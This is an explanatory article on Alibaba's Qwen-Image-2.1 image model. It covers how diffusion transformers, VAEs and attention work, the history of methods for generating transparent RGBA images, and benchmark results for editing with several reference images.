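# Qwen-Image-2.1: editing with up to ten reference images and native transparency

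## What reference images and transparency mean for an image model

Qwen-Image-2.1 is an image model from Alibaba's Qwen team that generates pictures from text and edits existing ones. The team released it with open weights on 20 September 2026, so anyone can download its parameters, the numbers set during training, but commercial use needs a separate licence, according to a gen-ai.news report from the same day. The part that makes the images has 7 billion parameters, as TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) reports. Users can give the model up to ten reference images, which show a person, object, style or setting that should appear in the result. The model can also produce images with an alpha channel, which records how opaque each pixel is, so that a logo or a glass bottle comes out ready to place over any background.

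### From a prompt to a picture

The first Qwen image model, described in the Qwen team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), combines three networks: a language model that also accepts images, a variational autoencoder (VAE) that compresses images, and a diffusion transformer (DiT) that generates images. Qwen-Image-2.1 uses the same three kinds of network. Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, a compressed repackaging of the model, contains only the DiT, so users have to load a VAE and the language model Qwen3-VL alongside it.

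A transformer operates on a list of tokens. Each token is a row of numbers that represents a piece of the input, such as a word, part of a word or a small square of an image. The language model splits the prompt into tokens and computes a row of numbers for each one that reflects its meaning in context, so "bank" in "river bank" gets different numbers from "bank" in "savings bank". The diffusion transformer receives these rows as its instructions.

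A picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels holds about 3.1 million colour values, so the model compresses it first. The VAE's encoder shrinks the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into pixels. In the first Qwen-Image, each position in the latent stands for a block of 8 × 8 pixels and holds 16 numbers, so the picture shrinks to 128 × 128 × 16, or about 262,000 numbers, a twelfth of the original. The diffusion transformer then groups the positions into blocks of two by two, which gives 4,096 image tokens. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on the direct predecessor of version 2.1, describes blocks of 16 × 16 pixels with 64 numbers each, which gives the same total on a grid with a quarter as many positions.

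The compression loses some detail. The Qwen team ran test images through the encoder and decoder and measured how closely the output matched the input, in decibels, where higher is better. The VAEs of the first version and version 2.0 both scored 33.42 on a standard collection of photographs. On images full of text, the score fell from 36.63 for the first version to 32.81 for version 2.0. Small lettering on a product label can therefore lose some sharpness before the generator starts.

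The diffusion transformer learns to turn noise into latents. During training, the developers take the latent z of a real picture and mix it with random noise ε:

z_t = t z + (1 − t) ε

Here t runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, the clean picture. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt, and must predict v = z − ε, the direction from the noise to the picture. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared error of that prediction. For example, if one number in the latent is 0.8 in the real picture and its noise value is −0.4, the mixture at t = 0.25 is −0.1. The correct prediction is 1.2, and moving the remaining three quarters of the way adds 0.9, which gives 0.8.

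When a user asks for a new picture, there is no real latent to aim for. The program fills a latent with noise, then repeats a denoising step in which it runs the network to get a direction and moves the latent a short distance that way. A single large step would produce a blur, because many different pictures are compatible with almost pure noise, and the prediction that minimises the squared error is roughly their average. As the latent takes shape, fewer pictures remain compatible with it and the prediction sharpens. Qwen-Image-2.1 takes 40 steps by default, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026). After the last step, the VAE's decoder turns the latent into pixels.

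Within each step the tokens have to influence one another, or the patch with the left eye would have nothing to do with the patch with the right. Attention is the operation that does this. From every token the network computes three rows of numbers, which the field calls the query, the key and the value. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. It then converts these scores into weights that sum to 1:

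w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the rows. The new content for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If w_ij is large, token i takes much of its content from token j. For the prompt "a snowman with a red scarf", the image tokens around the neck might put a lot of weight on "red" and "scarf". Nobody writes such rules by hand, since training sets the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values.

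Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of comparisons. The first Qwen-Image repeats these comparisons through 60 layers, with 24 separate sets of weights in each, and includes text and image tokens together.

### How a reference image enters

A reference image adds more tokens to the list. The first Qwen-Image produces these tokens in two ways. The language model processes the picture along with the instruction and produces tokens that capture what is in it, such as a woman, a kitchen or a blue coat. The VAE also encodes the picture into a latent, and the model appends that latent's tokens to those of the noisy latent. The Qwen team reports that the language model's tokens improve how well the result follows instructions, while the VAE's tokens help preserve visual detail and structure. Each image token carries a frame number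 in addition to its height and width coordinates, so the network can distinguish the reference from the picture it is generating.

Version 2.0 simplifies this. Its language model still processes both the picture and the text, but the image model then replaces the language model's picture tokens with the VAE's latent and joins that latent to the text tokens in one sequence.

In this design, the model generates the output from fresh noise rather than from the reference image. The reference's latent stays clean through every step and never becomes part of the result. The output draws on the reference only through attention. A token that will become part of a woman's cheek can attend to the reference tokens that show her cheek, even if she faces the other way in the new picture and stands in a different corner.

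A description in words constrains the image less than a reference picture does. "A woman of about sixty with short grey hair and round glasses" fits many faces, and a different starting noise will usually produce a different one. A longer description helps only up to a point, because people have no words for the exact spacing of a pair of eyes or the way the glaze has run on a particular vase. Qwen-Image-2.0 accepts prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens. At the first Qwen-Image model's rate, one reference picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels supplies 4,096 tokens, each tied to a place in the image.

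A reference image alone doesn't show what the user wants from it. A photograph of a woman in her kitchen could be there for her face, the evening light or the tiles behind her, and only the instruction specifies which. The model has to learn to relate instructions to images from examples, each with one or more input images, an instruction and the desired result. The training data for version 2.0 included sets with several input images, for tasks such as keeping a subject consistent, transferring a style from one image to another, and merging elements into one scene.

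When there are several reference images, the instruction must specify which person comes from which image and who wears whose coat. The model also needs more computation, because each image adds thousands of tokens to every attention computation. If a reference's keys and values stay the same from step to step, software can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them.

### Alpha, and one pixel worked through

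An ordinary digital image stores three values per pixel, for red, green and blue (RGB). *Qwen-Image-Layered* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the inconsistency in AI edits to this format, because it merges all of a picture's content into a single canvas, whereas professional design tools keep separate layers that a designer can change one at a time.

Each pixel in a layer needs a fourth value, alpha, to record how much of what lies beneath shows through. An alpha of 0 is fully transparent and 1 is fully opaque. Values in between occur in glass, smoke and thin fabric, and along the edges of solid objects, where a strand of hair, for example, may cover only part of a pixel. An image with this fourth value is called an RGBA image.

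Placing such a layer over a background is compositing, and it follows a short formula:

C = aF + (1 − a)B

F is the colour of the foreground, B the colour of the background, a the alpha and C the colour the viewer sees. The program applies the formula to red, green and blue in turn. *AlphaANYTHING* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a method for adding transparency to existing image models, uses the same formula and specifies linear colour values, which are proportional to the amount of light. Image files usually store values on a curve instead, so a program that blends the stored numbers directly will get somewhat different shades.

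A pure red pixel, F = (1, 0, 0), with an alpha of 0.5 looks pink over a white background and purple over a blue one. Over white, B = (1, 1, 1), the red channel is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and green and blue are each 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which gives (1, 0.5, 0.5). Over blue, B = (0, 0, 1), the same calculation gives (0.5, 0, 0.5).

Now suppose that only the pink pixel survives, in an ordinary RGB file, and a designer wants the original layer back in order to put it on a blue page. Even if the designer knows that the background was white, the file supplies three known values, the red, green and blue of C. There are four unknowns: the red, green and blue of F, and a. The formula gives three equations, and three equations do not in general fix four unknowns. Here are three layers that all produce the same pink over white:

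| Foreground colour F | Alpha | Result over white | Result over blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), pure red | 0.5 | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| (1, 0.33, 0.33), lighter red | 0.75 | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25, 0.5) |
| (1, 0.5, 0.5), pink | 1 | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) |

These are only samples, since every alpha from 0.5 to 1 has a matching foreground colour. Alpha can't be lower than 0.5 because the formula would then need a negative amount of green in F. All the candidates look the same over white, but over blue they range from purple to an unchanged pink, and a designer who picks the opaque one gets flat pink instead of coloured glass. If the background is also unknown, its three values bring the number of unknowns to seven.

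Extra information can determine the layer's alpha. A second picture of the same layer over blue would be enough. Between the two pictures, the background's red value falls from 1 to 0 and the visible red value falls from 1 to 0.5, so half of the background shows through and alpha must be 0.5. Knowing in advance that the object is pure red would also be enough. Some pixels have only one solution even without this extra information. For example, a pure red pixel on white must be opaque, because any transparency would let some of the white's green and blue through.

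### Matting and native transparency

Matting means estimating alpha for an object in an ordinary image. It has to solve the pink-pixel problem across the whole picture, usually without knowing the background behind the object, so it needs evidence from outside each pixel. Classical methods take a trimap, a rough map that marks areas as certainly object, certainly background or uncertain. Neighbouring pixels also help, as do patterns a network has learned from other pictures. Matting can work well for a cat in front of a plain wall, because nearly every pixel has an alpha of 0 or 1 and only the fringe of fur is uncertain. A wine glass is much harder because most of its pixels mix glass with background, and each of those pixels allows a range of answers.

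With native transparency, the model generates the alpha channel along with the colours. It can render a pane of red glass as pure red at an alpha of 0.5, with no background colour mixed in that would need to be subtracted. Wang and colleagues add that matting typically recovers only the visible part of an object, while a generator can also fill in parts hidden by something else. Since 2024 researchers have built native transparency in several ways, many of which change the VAE because it normally has no fourth channel.

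A model with native transparency can still produce a poor alpha channel. A model trained on few images of transparent objects may well render the red glass as opaque, and the error will then appear on every background the image is placed over. The ambiguity also returns when a user gives the model an ordinary photograph and asks for the bottle in it on a transparent background. The user doesn't need a separate background-removal tool, but the photograph has only three values per pixel, so the model must estimate the missing alpha from what it learned about other bottles.

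## How models learned to make transparent images, 2024 to August 2026

Developers train image models on billions of captioned RGB pictures. Transparent pictures are much rarer, and commercial stock sites hold most of the good ones. *Transparent Image Layer Diffusion using Latent Transparency* (Zhang and Agrawala, 2024) noted that the largest open collections often had fewer than 50,000 images. That is very few for training a generator from scratch, so most teams have adapted one that already works well in RGB.

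A trained generator works well only on latents that resemble those in its training data. If developers change the VAE so that its latents also carry alpha, the generator receives unfamiliar latents and its images can degrade badly. A successful method has to add alpha while changing the latents as little as possible.

### LayerDiffuse: hiding alpha in the latent

Zhang and Agrawala's system, known as LayerDiffuse, leaves the original VAE untouched. A new encoder takes a picture's colours and alpha and computes a small offset, which the program adds to the ordinary latent x:

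x_a = x + x_ε

To keep the offset x_ε harmless, training runs the adjusted latent through the original decoder D and penalises any change in the picture I that comes out:

loss = ‖I − D(x + x_ε)‖²

A second new network learns to recover the alpha and the colours from the adjusted latent. This works because neural networks can hide one image inside tiny changes to another. Since the latents hardly changed, Zhang and Agrawala could fine-tune an existing generator, Stable Diffusion XL, on them.

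LayerDiffuse's training set began with 20,000 images from five stock sites and grew over 25 rounds of training. In each round the model generated 10,000 images, and people picked 1,000 to add to the set. At the start, 61% of samples had an obvious defect, such as opaque glass or an empty canvas. After the twentieth round, 5% did. After all 25 rounds, the model generated 5 million more images, and automatic filters kept 1 million. Nearly all of the final training set was therefore the model's own output, including any mistakes the filters missed.

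In a study with 14 participants, people preferred LayerDiffuse's images 97% of the time over those of two pipelines that generated an ordinary picture and then applied automatic matting. Against images from the stock site Adobe Stock, they chose LayerDiffuse's 45% of the time. The study didn't compare LayerDiffuse with matting based on a trimap carefully drawn by a designer.

The method needs two extra networks. It also exposed a problem with all transparent images. A glass cup generated on its own is easy to reuse, but it can look wrong in a warmly lit room because compositing only mixes colours and can't bend light or cast a shadow. LayerDiffuse can instead generate the cup to suit a particular room, but the cup's image then includes that room's lighting, which makes it harder to reuse elsewhere.

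Other researchers soon combined LayerDiffuse's VAE with video generators to make transparent video. *Wan-Alpha++* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting alpha was often unstable, because an image VAE doesn't model how one frame follows another.

### AlphaVAE: a fourth channel

It would be simpler to give the VAE a fourth channel. Zhang and Agrawala tried this and found that training was very unstable and the results sometimes collapsed. *AlphaVAE* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) got it to work in July 2025.

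AlphaVAE starts from an existing RGB VAE and widens only the encoder's first layer and the decoder's last layer, from three channels to four. The new weights start at zero, and the decoder's alpha output starts at 1. So before further training, the network behaves exactly like the old VAE and marks every pixel as opaque.

During training, a penalty keeps the new encoder's latents for opaque pictures close to the old encoder's. The team tested the penalty by fine-tuning a generator with and without it and comparing FID scores, which measure how much a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones (lower is better). On AIM-500, a standard set of 500 matting photographs, the score was 155.7 with the penalty and 161.5 without it. LayerDiffuse scored 160.3, slightly better than the version without the penalty. On the team's own test set, the penalty made little difference (74.1 with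 it and 74.6 without).

The team also had to decide how to measure a reconstruction error. Over a white background, half-transparent red and opaque pink look identical, so a comparison over white would miss the mistake. If P is the difference in colour multiplied by alpha, and Δ is the difference in alpha, then the visible difference over a background colour b is

P − bΔ

For the red and pink pixels, P is 0.5 in every channel and Δ is 0.5, so the pixels differ by 0 over white (b = 1) and by 0.5 over black (b = 0). AlphaVAE's training averages the squared difference over many background colours, weighted by how often each occurs in a large photo collection, so it penalises this error.

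AlphaVAE needed only 7,722 training images, compared with a million for LayerDiffuse. They came from matting datasets, which already pair cut-out objects with accurate alpha. On AIM-500, AlphaVAE scored 36.9 decibels for image reconstruction, against 32.1 for LayerDiffuse. Part of that gap may come from the VAE this version started from, which belongs to a newer generator, FLUX.1. When AlphaVAE started from the same VAE as LayerDiffuse, it scored 35.7 decibels but did worse than LayerDiffuse on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people (0.050 against 0.042, lower is better).

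AlphaVAE needs no extra networks and far less data, but it alters the original VAE. Its small dataset also limits what it can learn about glass and liquids, since only 456 of the 8,124 images for training and testing come from the collection devoted to transparent objects. Widening the VAE nevertheless became the usual approach, used by Qwen-Image-Layered, OmniAlpha and UniWorld-Design.

### Qwen-Image-Layered: one picture, several layers

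In December 2025 the Qwen team applied the recipe to a different task with Qwen-Image-Layered, which splits a finished RGB picture into several RGBA layers. In its announcement, Qwen recoloured one layer, replaced a girl with a boy, reworded a text, and deleted, resized and moved objects. Editing one layer leaves the others unchanged. A user can ask for three layers or eight, and can split any of them again.

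The layers should add up to the original picture. Starting from C_0 = 0, the program places them one at a time from back to front:

C_i = a_i F_i + (1 − a_i) C_(i−1)

This is the ordinary compositing formula, with the layers already placed serving as the background. After the last layer, C_N should equal the input image. Many stacks meet that condition, including a useless one that puts the whole picture in a single opaque layer, so the model has to learn from designers' files how a person would want the picture divided into layers.

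Yin and colleagues widened the first Qwen-Image model's VAE in the same way as AlphaVAE and trained it on both opaque and transparent images. An earlier decomposition method used one VAE for the input picture and another for the output layers, so its generator had to translate between two kinds of latent. The new VAE encodes both in the same format. On AIM-500 it reached 38.8 decibels, against 36.9 for the better AlphaVAE, though the two were again built from different starting VAEs.

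To make N layers, the program fills N latents with noise, and the diffusion transformer denoises them together, in the same sequence as the text tokens and the clean latent of the input picture. Every image token has a layer number as well as height and width coordinates. The input is numbered −1 and the output layers are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the same weights can produce different numbers of layers. Attention runs across all the layers. If a cat sits on a sofa, the model can use information from both the cat's layer and the sofa's layer to place a patch of fur in the right one.

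Many earlier tools removed the front object, filled in the hole behind it and then repeated this on what was left, so a mistake in the first cut carried over into every later layer. Producing the layers together avoids that but takes a lot of computation. Each 1024 × 1024 pixel picture uses 4,096 tokens, so eight layers and the input use 36,864 tokens and require 81 times as many attention comparisons as one picture.

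The team trained the model in three stages, starting from Qwen-Image:

1. For 500,000 steps it learned to generate ordinary pictures and single transparent pictures from text, which adapted it to the new VAE.
2. For 400,000 steps it learned to generate a whole stack of layers from text, together with the picture they form.
3. For another 400,000 steps it received a finished picture and learned to produce its layers.

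The data for the second and third stages came from Photoshop files, which store a design's layers separately. The team discarded flawed layers and those that made no visible difference. Some files had hundreds of layers, so the team also merged layers that didn't overlap, and it capped each training stack at 20 layers.

The team tested the model on Crello, a collection of graphic designs with known layers, using two measures. Colour error is the average colour difference between the predicted and correct layers, measured where the correct layer is visible. Alpha overlap, also called soft IoU, adds up the smaller of the predicted and correct alpha at every pixel and divides by the sum of the larger ones. A perfect match scores 1. If the model predicts a fully opaque layer where the correct alpha is 0.5 throughout, the score is 0.5.

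Qwen-Image-Layered had a colour error of 0.059 and an alpha overlap of 0.871. LayerD, the best of the earlier tools tested, had 0.071 and 0.752. The team had first fine-tuned its model on Crello's training designs, so these scores don't describe how the general model does on an unfamiliar design. The team also trained versions with some of the components missing:

| Version | Colour error (lower is better) | Alpha overlap (higher is better) |
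|---|---|---|
| None of the three components | 0.281 | 0.373 |
| With layer numbers | 0.189 | 0.584 |
| With layer numbers and the shared VAE | 0.165 | 0.650 |
| With all three, including staged training | 0.059 | 0.871 |

Staged training and layer numbers helped most. Without layer numbers, the network couldn't distinguish the layers. The shared VAE helped less, which suggests the harder problem by this point was learning to separate a picture into sensible layers.

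The evidence on editing is weaker. Yin and colleagues show selected examples in which Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, the team's instruction-based editor, struggles to move or resize objects and shifts pixels elsewhere in the picture. Qwen-Image-Layered avoids both problems, but a person makes the edit by hand after the model splits the picture into layers.

The team tuned the released weights to decompose images into layers, and says they do poorly at generating layers directly from text. The version from the second training stage can generate layers from text, but in the team's comparison the results looked better when Qwen-Image first made a flat picture and the decomposition model then split it.

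Yin and colleagues published the work at CVPR 2026, a leading computer vision conference, and others have since built on the weights. One example is *Stable Layers*, a small add-on trained with a vision-language model as its teacher. The base model takes up about 40 GB, so the add-on's developers suggest a data-centre graphics card with 80 GB of memory.

### OmniAlpha and Wan-Image: transparency in broader models

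*OmniAlpha* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines five transparency tasks in a single model, which generates transparent images from text, removes objects, mattes the main subject of a photograph, mattes any object the user names, and splits a picture into foreground and background. The first version appeared in November 2025, a month before Qwen-Image-Layered. All four people who wrote AlphaVAE also worked on OmniAlpha.

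OmniAlpha starts from Qwen-Image-Edit and replaces its VAE with a four-channel one. It treats every task as turning some number of RGBA images into some number of others. Matting, for example, takes one image and returns one, and splitting a picture takes one and returns two. As in Qwen-Image-Layered, the model uses an extra coordinate to distinguish the images. A single set of weights is trained on about 114,000 examples across the five tasks, so generation from text, which has only 8,124 examples, can benefit from what the model learns about alpha in the other tasks.

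A revision in April 2026 added reinforcement learning. Ordinary training averages the error over the whole latent, so a few bad pixels along a strand of hair barely raise the average. In the added stage, the model produces several results for the same request, and a program compares the finished images with the correct answer, scoring the layers, the recombined picture, the background and the alpha along edges separately. Training then favours the results that score above the group's average.

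This improved alpha overlap in decomposition from 0.683 to 0.707. In automatic matting, it reduced the total alpha error on AIM-500 only from 9.2 to 9.1. Ordinary training on the combined tasks had already produced almost all of the improvement over the best earlier tool tested, which had an error of 34.3.

In the team's decomposition test, Qwen-Image-Layered had a lower alpha overlap than OmniAlpha (0.659 against 0.707) but a slightly smaller colour error (0.098 against 0.103). OmniAlpha may have had an advantage because it had learned object removal from the training portion of the collection that supplied the test pictures. ObjectClear, a specialist tool, still did better at object removal. Later work, including AlphaANYTHING by Wang and colleagues, used OmniAlpha as a baseline.

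By April 2026 a general-purpose image model could also produce transparent images. *Wan-Image* (2026), from the Wan team, another group at Alibaba, describes a model that generates and edits ordinary pictures and can also output an alpha channel. Its four-channel VAE compresses images more than Qwen-Image-Layered's does. Each position in its latent represents 16 × 16 pixels and holds 48 numbers, so a 1024 × 1024 pixel picture becomes about 197,000 numbers, compared with 262,000 in Qwen-Image-Layered.

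Strong compression makes soft edges harder to preserve, and a poor reconstruction leaves black or white fringes around an object. The Wan team's training loss therefore covers visible colour, alpha and transparent edges. The team trained the VAE first on 256 × 256 pixel images, then on mixed sizes. In the last stage, they added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell reconstructions from real RGBA images, which pushes the VAE towards sharper detail.

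On 500 transparent images, Wan-Image's VAE scored 38.3 decibels, Qwen-Image-Layered's 37.9 and AlphaVAE's 36.8. The first two were nearly equal on the other two measures, so Wan-Image's VAE achieved about the same quality with a smaller latent. These scores cover only the VAE, and a generator can still produce a latent with the wrong alpha, which the VAE then decodes faithfully.

### UniWorld-Design: a prompt for each layer

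Qwen-Image-Layered lets the user choose how many layers to make, but not what goes into each. In August 2026, *UniWorld-Design* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) added that control. It has one model that makes single transparent images from text and another that splits pictures into layers. A user can ask the second model to split a poster into four layers (the background, the person, the decorations and the text) or to extract just one of them.

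The splitting model takes a general instruction and a prompt for each layer. Image tokens in the person's layer can attend to the general instruction and the prompt for the person, but not to the other layers' prompts. Image tokens in all layers can attend to one another, so the layers fit together.

Li and colleagues also trained the model to draw the parts of an object that another object covers. If a cup hides part of a plate, a model that copies only visible pixels leaves a hole in the plate, which shows when someone moves the cup. Photoshop files often contain the whole plate, and the team kept those hidden pixels in its training examples.

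Li and colleagues compared UniWorld-Design with Qwen-Image-Layered on 512 Crello designs, requesting four layers from each. UniWorld-Design's colour error was 37% lower (0.126 against 0.201), and its alpha overlap was 34% higher (0.733 against 0.545). Qwen-Image-Layered's scores in this test were far worse than the 0.059 and 0.871 reported in its own paper, mostly because the two tests differ. Li and colleagues used the official script and a fixed number of layers, while the Qwen team had fine-tuned its model on Crello. UniWorld-Design also had the advantage of prompts for individual layers, which Qwen-Image-Layered can't take.

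Even so, a third of UniWorld-Design's layers were blank or covered in a semi-transparent haze, against 42% for Qwen-Image-Layered. A vision-language model rated UniWorld-Design higher overall but lower for clean alpha edges, at 2.90 out of 5 against 3.33. UniWorld-Design's text-to-image model followed prompts more closely than OmniAlpha, but OmniAlpha's pictures were closer to real design elements, with an FID of 88 against 117.

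## How Qwen's models came to accept several reference images, August 2025 to July 2026

The Qwen team released the weights of its first image model, Qwen-Image, on 4 August 2025. Two weeks later it added Qwen-Image-Edit, which edits a picture according to an instruction. It accepts only one input image, according to the project's page. The day after the editor's release, Qwen found that it was performing worse than intended and told users to update the software that runs it. Qwen expected the update to help especially with preserving people's identity. It also warned that edits can become unstable unless a language model rewrites the user's instruction first.

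### Two paths for one picture

An image-editing model has to preserve whatever the user didn't ask to change. It also has to keep the scene coherent when something large changes, so that a person in a new pose is still the same person. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes a separate path into the model for the information each requirement depends on.

The picture's meaning reaches the diffusion transformer through Qwen2.5-VL, a language model with 7 billion parameters that also accepts images. Its parameters stay fixed while the diffusion transformer trains. Qwen2.5-VL always receives the same instruction, to describe the picture's main features and explain how the user's request should alter them, but it doesn't write the description out. Instead, the program takes the rows of numbers from its last layer, which combine information from the picture and the request, and passes them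 to the diffusion transformer in place of an ordinary text prompt.

The VAE encodes the input image's appearance in a latent, which is joined to the noisy latent of the image being generated. If a photograph shows a chipped white mug beside a white teapot and the user asks for a blue mug, the language model's tokens can identify the mug and the requested change. The exact outline of the chip is more likely to come from the VAE's latent, which keeps much finer detail.

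The team trained the model jointly on generating pictures from text, editing pictures, and reproducing an input picture. Reproducing the input helps the diffusion transformer interpret the language model's numerical output. The team also treated drawing an object from a new viewpoint as a kind of editing. This training is useful for working with reference images, which rarely show a subject from the angle the user wants.

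### How position codes keep images apart

Attention compares tokens by content, so the network needs some other way to tell where each patch belongs. Qwen-Image rotates the numbers in every query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. Two numbers from a query can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface, and the matching two from a key as another arrow. If the arrows have lengths |q| and |k| and directions α and β, and their tokens have positions m and n, this pair of arrows adds

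|q| |k| cos(α − β + (m − n)θ)

to the attention score, where θ is a fixed angle. Only the distance m − n matters, so the same rule works anywhere in the picture. With two arrows of length 1 that start in the same direction and θ = 0.5 radians, the contribution is 1 for tokens at the same position, 0.88 for tokens one place apart and 0.54 for tokens two places apart. Training can also learn starting directions that make the score peak at some other distance.

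Some pairs of numbers encode height and others encode width. The team counts height and width from the centre of the image and places the text tokens along a diagonal, so each token has equal height and width numbers. An earlier method, used in ByteDance's Seedream 3.0, put the text in a single row, which made some of the text's position codes look like those of the image's middle row.

Editing creates another clash of coordinates, because the input and output images both have a patch at the top left. A third coordinate, the frame number, distinguishes them. To copy an unchanged patch of wall, the network can learn to attend to the same height and width one frame away. If an object has to move, the network must find it by content instead. The scheme extends easily to more input images, since each can have its own frame number.

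### September 2025: two or three images

Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, released on 22 September 2025, was the first of these models to accept several images. Qwen kept the earlier design and trained the model further "via image concatenation". Qwen doesn't explain the term, but it most likely means that the latents of all the inputs join the same long sequence.

The model can combine two people, a person and a product, or a person and a scene. In Qwen's example code, the user supplies pictures of two bears, one a magician and the other an alchemist, and asks the model to show them facing each other in a park. An input image can also control the composition without appearing in the result. For example, a map of a body's joints can set the pose of a person from another photograph. Qwen says the model works best with one to three input images.

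### Why each extra image makes the task harder

More reference images give the model more ways to combine them incorrectly. Three people can wear three coats in six arrangements, and eight people can wear eight coats in 40,320, but the user wants only one arrangement. The instruction has to specify it, and the model has to match each phrase to the right image.

The right reference also has more competition for attention. Suppose an output token needs one particular reference token, whose score is 8 higher than that of every other reference token. By the attention formula, its share of the weight given to the references is

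e⁸ / (e⁸ + N − 1)

where N is the number of reference tokens. At 4,096 tokens per reference, the share is 42% with one reference and 8% with eight. Real scores are much less uniform, and training can widen the gap between the right token and the rest. But a model that has practised only with three references has had no reason to learn scores that hold up against eight.

Detail gets lost because the output stays the same size however many reference images are supplied. If eight people share one picture, each gets about 512 tokens, even with no background, while each person's reference may have supplied 4,096.

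Eight references and the output also require about 20 times as many attention comparisons as one reference and the output. Shrinking each reference to 512 × 512 pixels would cut its tokens to a quarter but would lose more detail.

### MultiBanana: what happened to the scores

*MultiBanana* (Oshima, Miyake and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark to measure these difficulties. It has 3,769 tasks, each with an instruction and one to eight reference images. Of these tasks, 264 use one reference, 907 use two, and 2,598 use three or more. In tasks with three or more references, the model must do one of four things: combine several objects, place objects in a given background, apply a local change taken from one reference, or give the whole scene the lighting or style of one reference.

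Some references are real photographs and pictures from the web, and others came from image generators. Google's Gemini wrote the instructions, and Gemini and people removed tasks that were nonsensical or too easy. Many of the remaining tasks are deliberately difficult. In 28% the references mix different kinds of image, such as a photograph and a cartoon, and in 36% they differ in scale or viewpoint.

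Two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, scored each result from 1 to 10 on five criteria. The total gives most weight to following the instruction (I) and matching the references (R):

total = (3I + 3R + B + P + V) / 9

B measures how well subjects fit the background, P measures physical realism, and V measures visual quality. The table shows the totals averaged across the four kinds of task. DreamOmni2 is another open model, and the last two columns show results for commercial models from Google and OpenAI.

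| References | Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | DreamOmni2 | Nano Banana | GPT-Image-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 |

All four models got worse. The commercial models usually included every subject but produced crowded or distorted scenes, while DreamOmni2 tended to leave subjects out of an otherwise clean picture. A picture that scores 1 for both instruction and references but 8 for everything else still totals 3.3, so a model can get DreamOmni2's scores with attractive pictures that don't follow the instruction or match the references.

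Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 failed more completely. Its total score of 1.5 means that its three quality scores averaged at most 2.5, so the pictures themselves were badly degraded. Oshima and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on no more than three references, so a fourth would be unfamiliar input. This fits Qwen's own advice, but the model's score had already fallen from 7.5 with one reference to 3.7 with two, while GPT-Image-1's fell from 7.8 to 6.6 on the same tasks.

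Qwen-Image-Edit-2509's scores also varied by type of task. On tasks with two reference images, a third judge, Qwen3-VL, gave it 8.0 for transferring a hairstyle and 7.6 for replacing one subject with another, but only 4.3 for changing a background and 3.4 for transferring a style.

On 32 samples that three people also rated, the judges' scores had a correlation with the human scores of 0.69 for GPT-5 and 0.57 for Gemini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A difference of a few tenths between two models therefore means little, but the drop from 4.0 to 1.5 is much too large to be judging error.

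### December 2025: better group portraits, same limit

Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 followed in December 2025. Qwen says it has less "image drift", apparently meaning unwanted changes to the rest of a picture during an edit. Version 2509 had mainly improved consistency for single subjects, and 2511 extended this to groups, so that a user could combine two portraits into one group photograph. The team also built in the effects of several popular user-made add-ons, including one that shows a subject from a new viewpoint. Qwen's announcement includes sample pictures to support these claims, but no scores.

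In September 2026, *AutoRef* (Oshima, Onoda and colleagues, 2026) reported an outside test of the model on part of MultiBanana. The model scored 5.06 with three references and 4.44 with four, then fell sharply to 1.89 with five. These scores are plain averages of the five criteria, with Qwen3-VL as the judge, so they aren't comparable with the table above.

The same experiment tested whether clearer prompts could reduce confusion between references. The AutoRef software has a language model write a prompt that assigns each requested element to its reference. It then generates three drafts, checks them for missing or duplicated subjects, and keeps the best. This raised 2511's score to 6.95 with three references and 5.69 with four, but with five the score stayed at 1.87. With five references, FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, a smaller open model, improved from 5.19 to 6.36.

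### February 2026: one model for generation and editing

The Qwen team kept separate models for generation and editing until February 2026, when it released Qwen-Image-2.0. The new model does both with 7 billion parameters, down from 20 billion, according to The Decoder. Because a single model does both, any improvement in generation also benefits editing. One of Qwen's demonstrations merges two photographs of the same person into a group picture, so it doesn't show whether the model would mix up two different faces.

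The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* followed in May. The model accepts inputs that alternate several pictures with passages of text. Because it keeps only the VAE's latent for each picture, each reference adds fewer tokens than in the two-path design, though the text tokens can still carry information about what the pictures show.

The editing data mixed multi-image tasks with single-image ones, such as replacing a background or restoring a photograph. The team began with generation alone, on images of 256 × 256 pixels, and then added editing at the same size. Synthetic data came in at 512 pixels, and the largest images had 2,048 pixels a side. Training had three main phases:

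| Phase | Steps | Image size in pixels | Share of editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 700,000 | 256 to 512 | 10% |
| Continued pre-training | 250,000 | 512 to 2,048 | 30% |
| Fine-tuning on selected images | 10,000 | 512 to 2,048 | 30% |

Editing was therefore equivalent to 148,000 of the 960,000 steps, or about 15%. The published breakdown doesn't separate single-image from multi-image editing, so the amount of training with several references is unknown.

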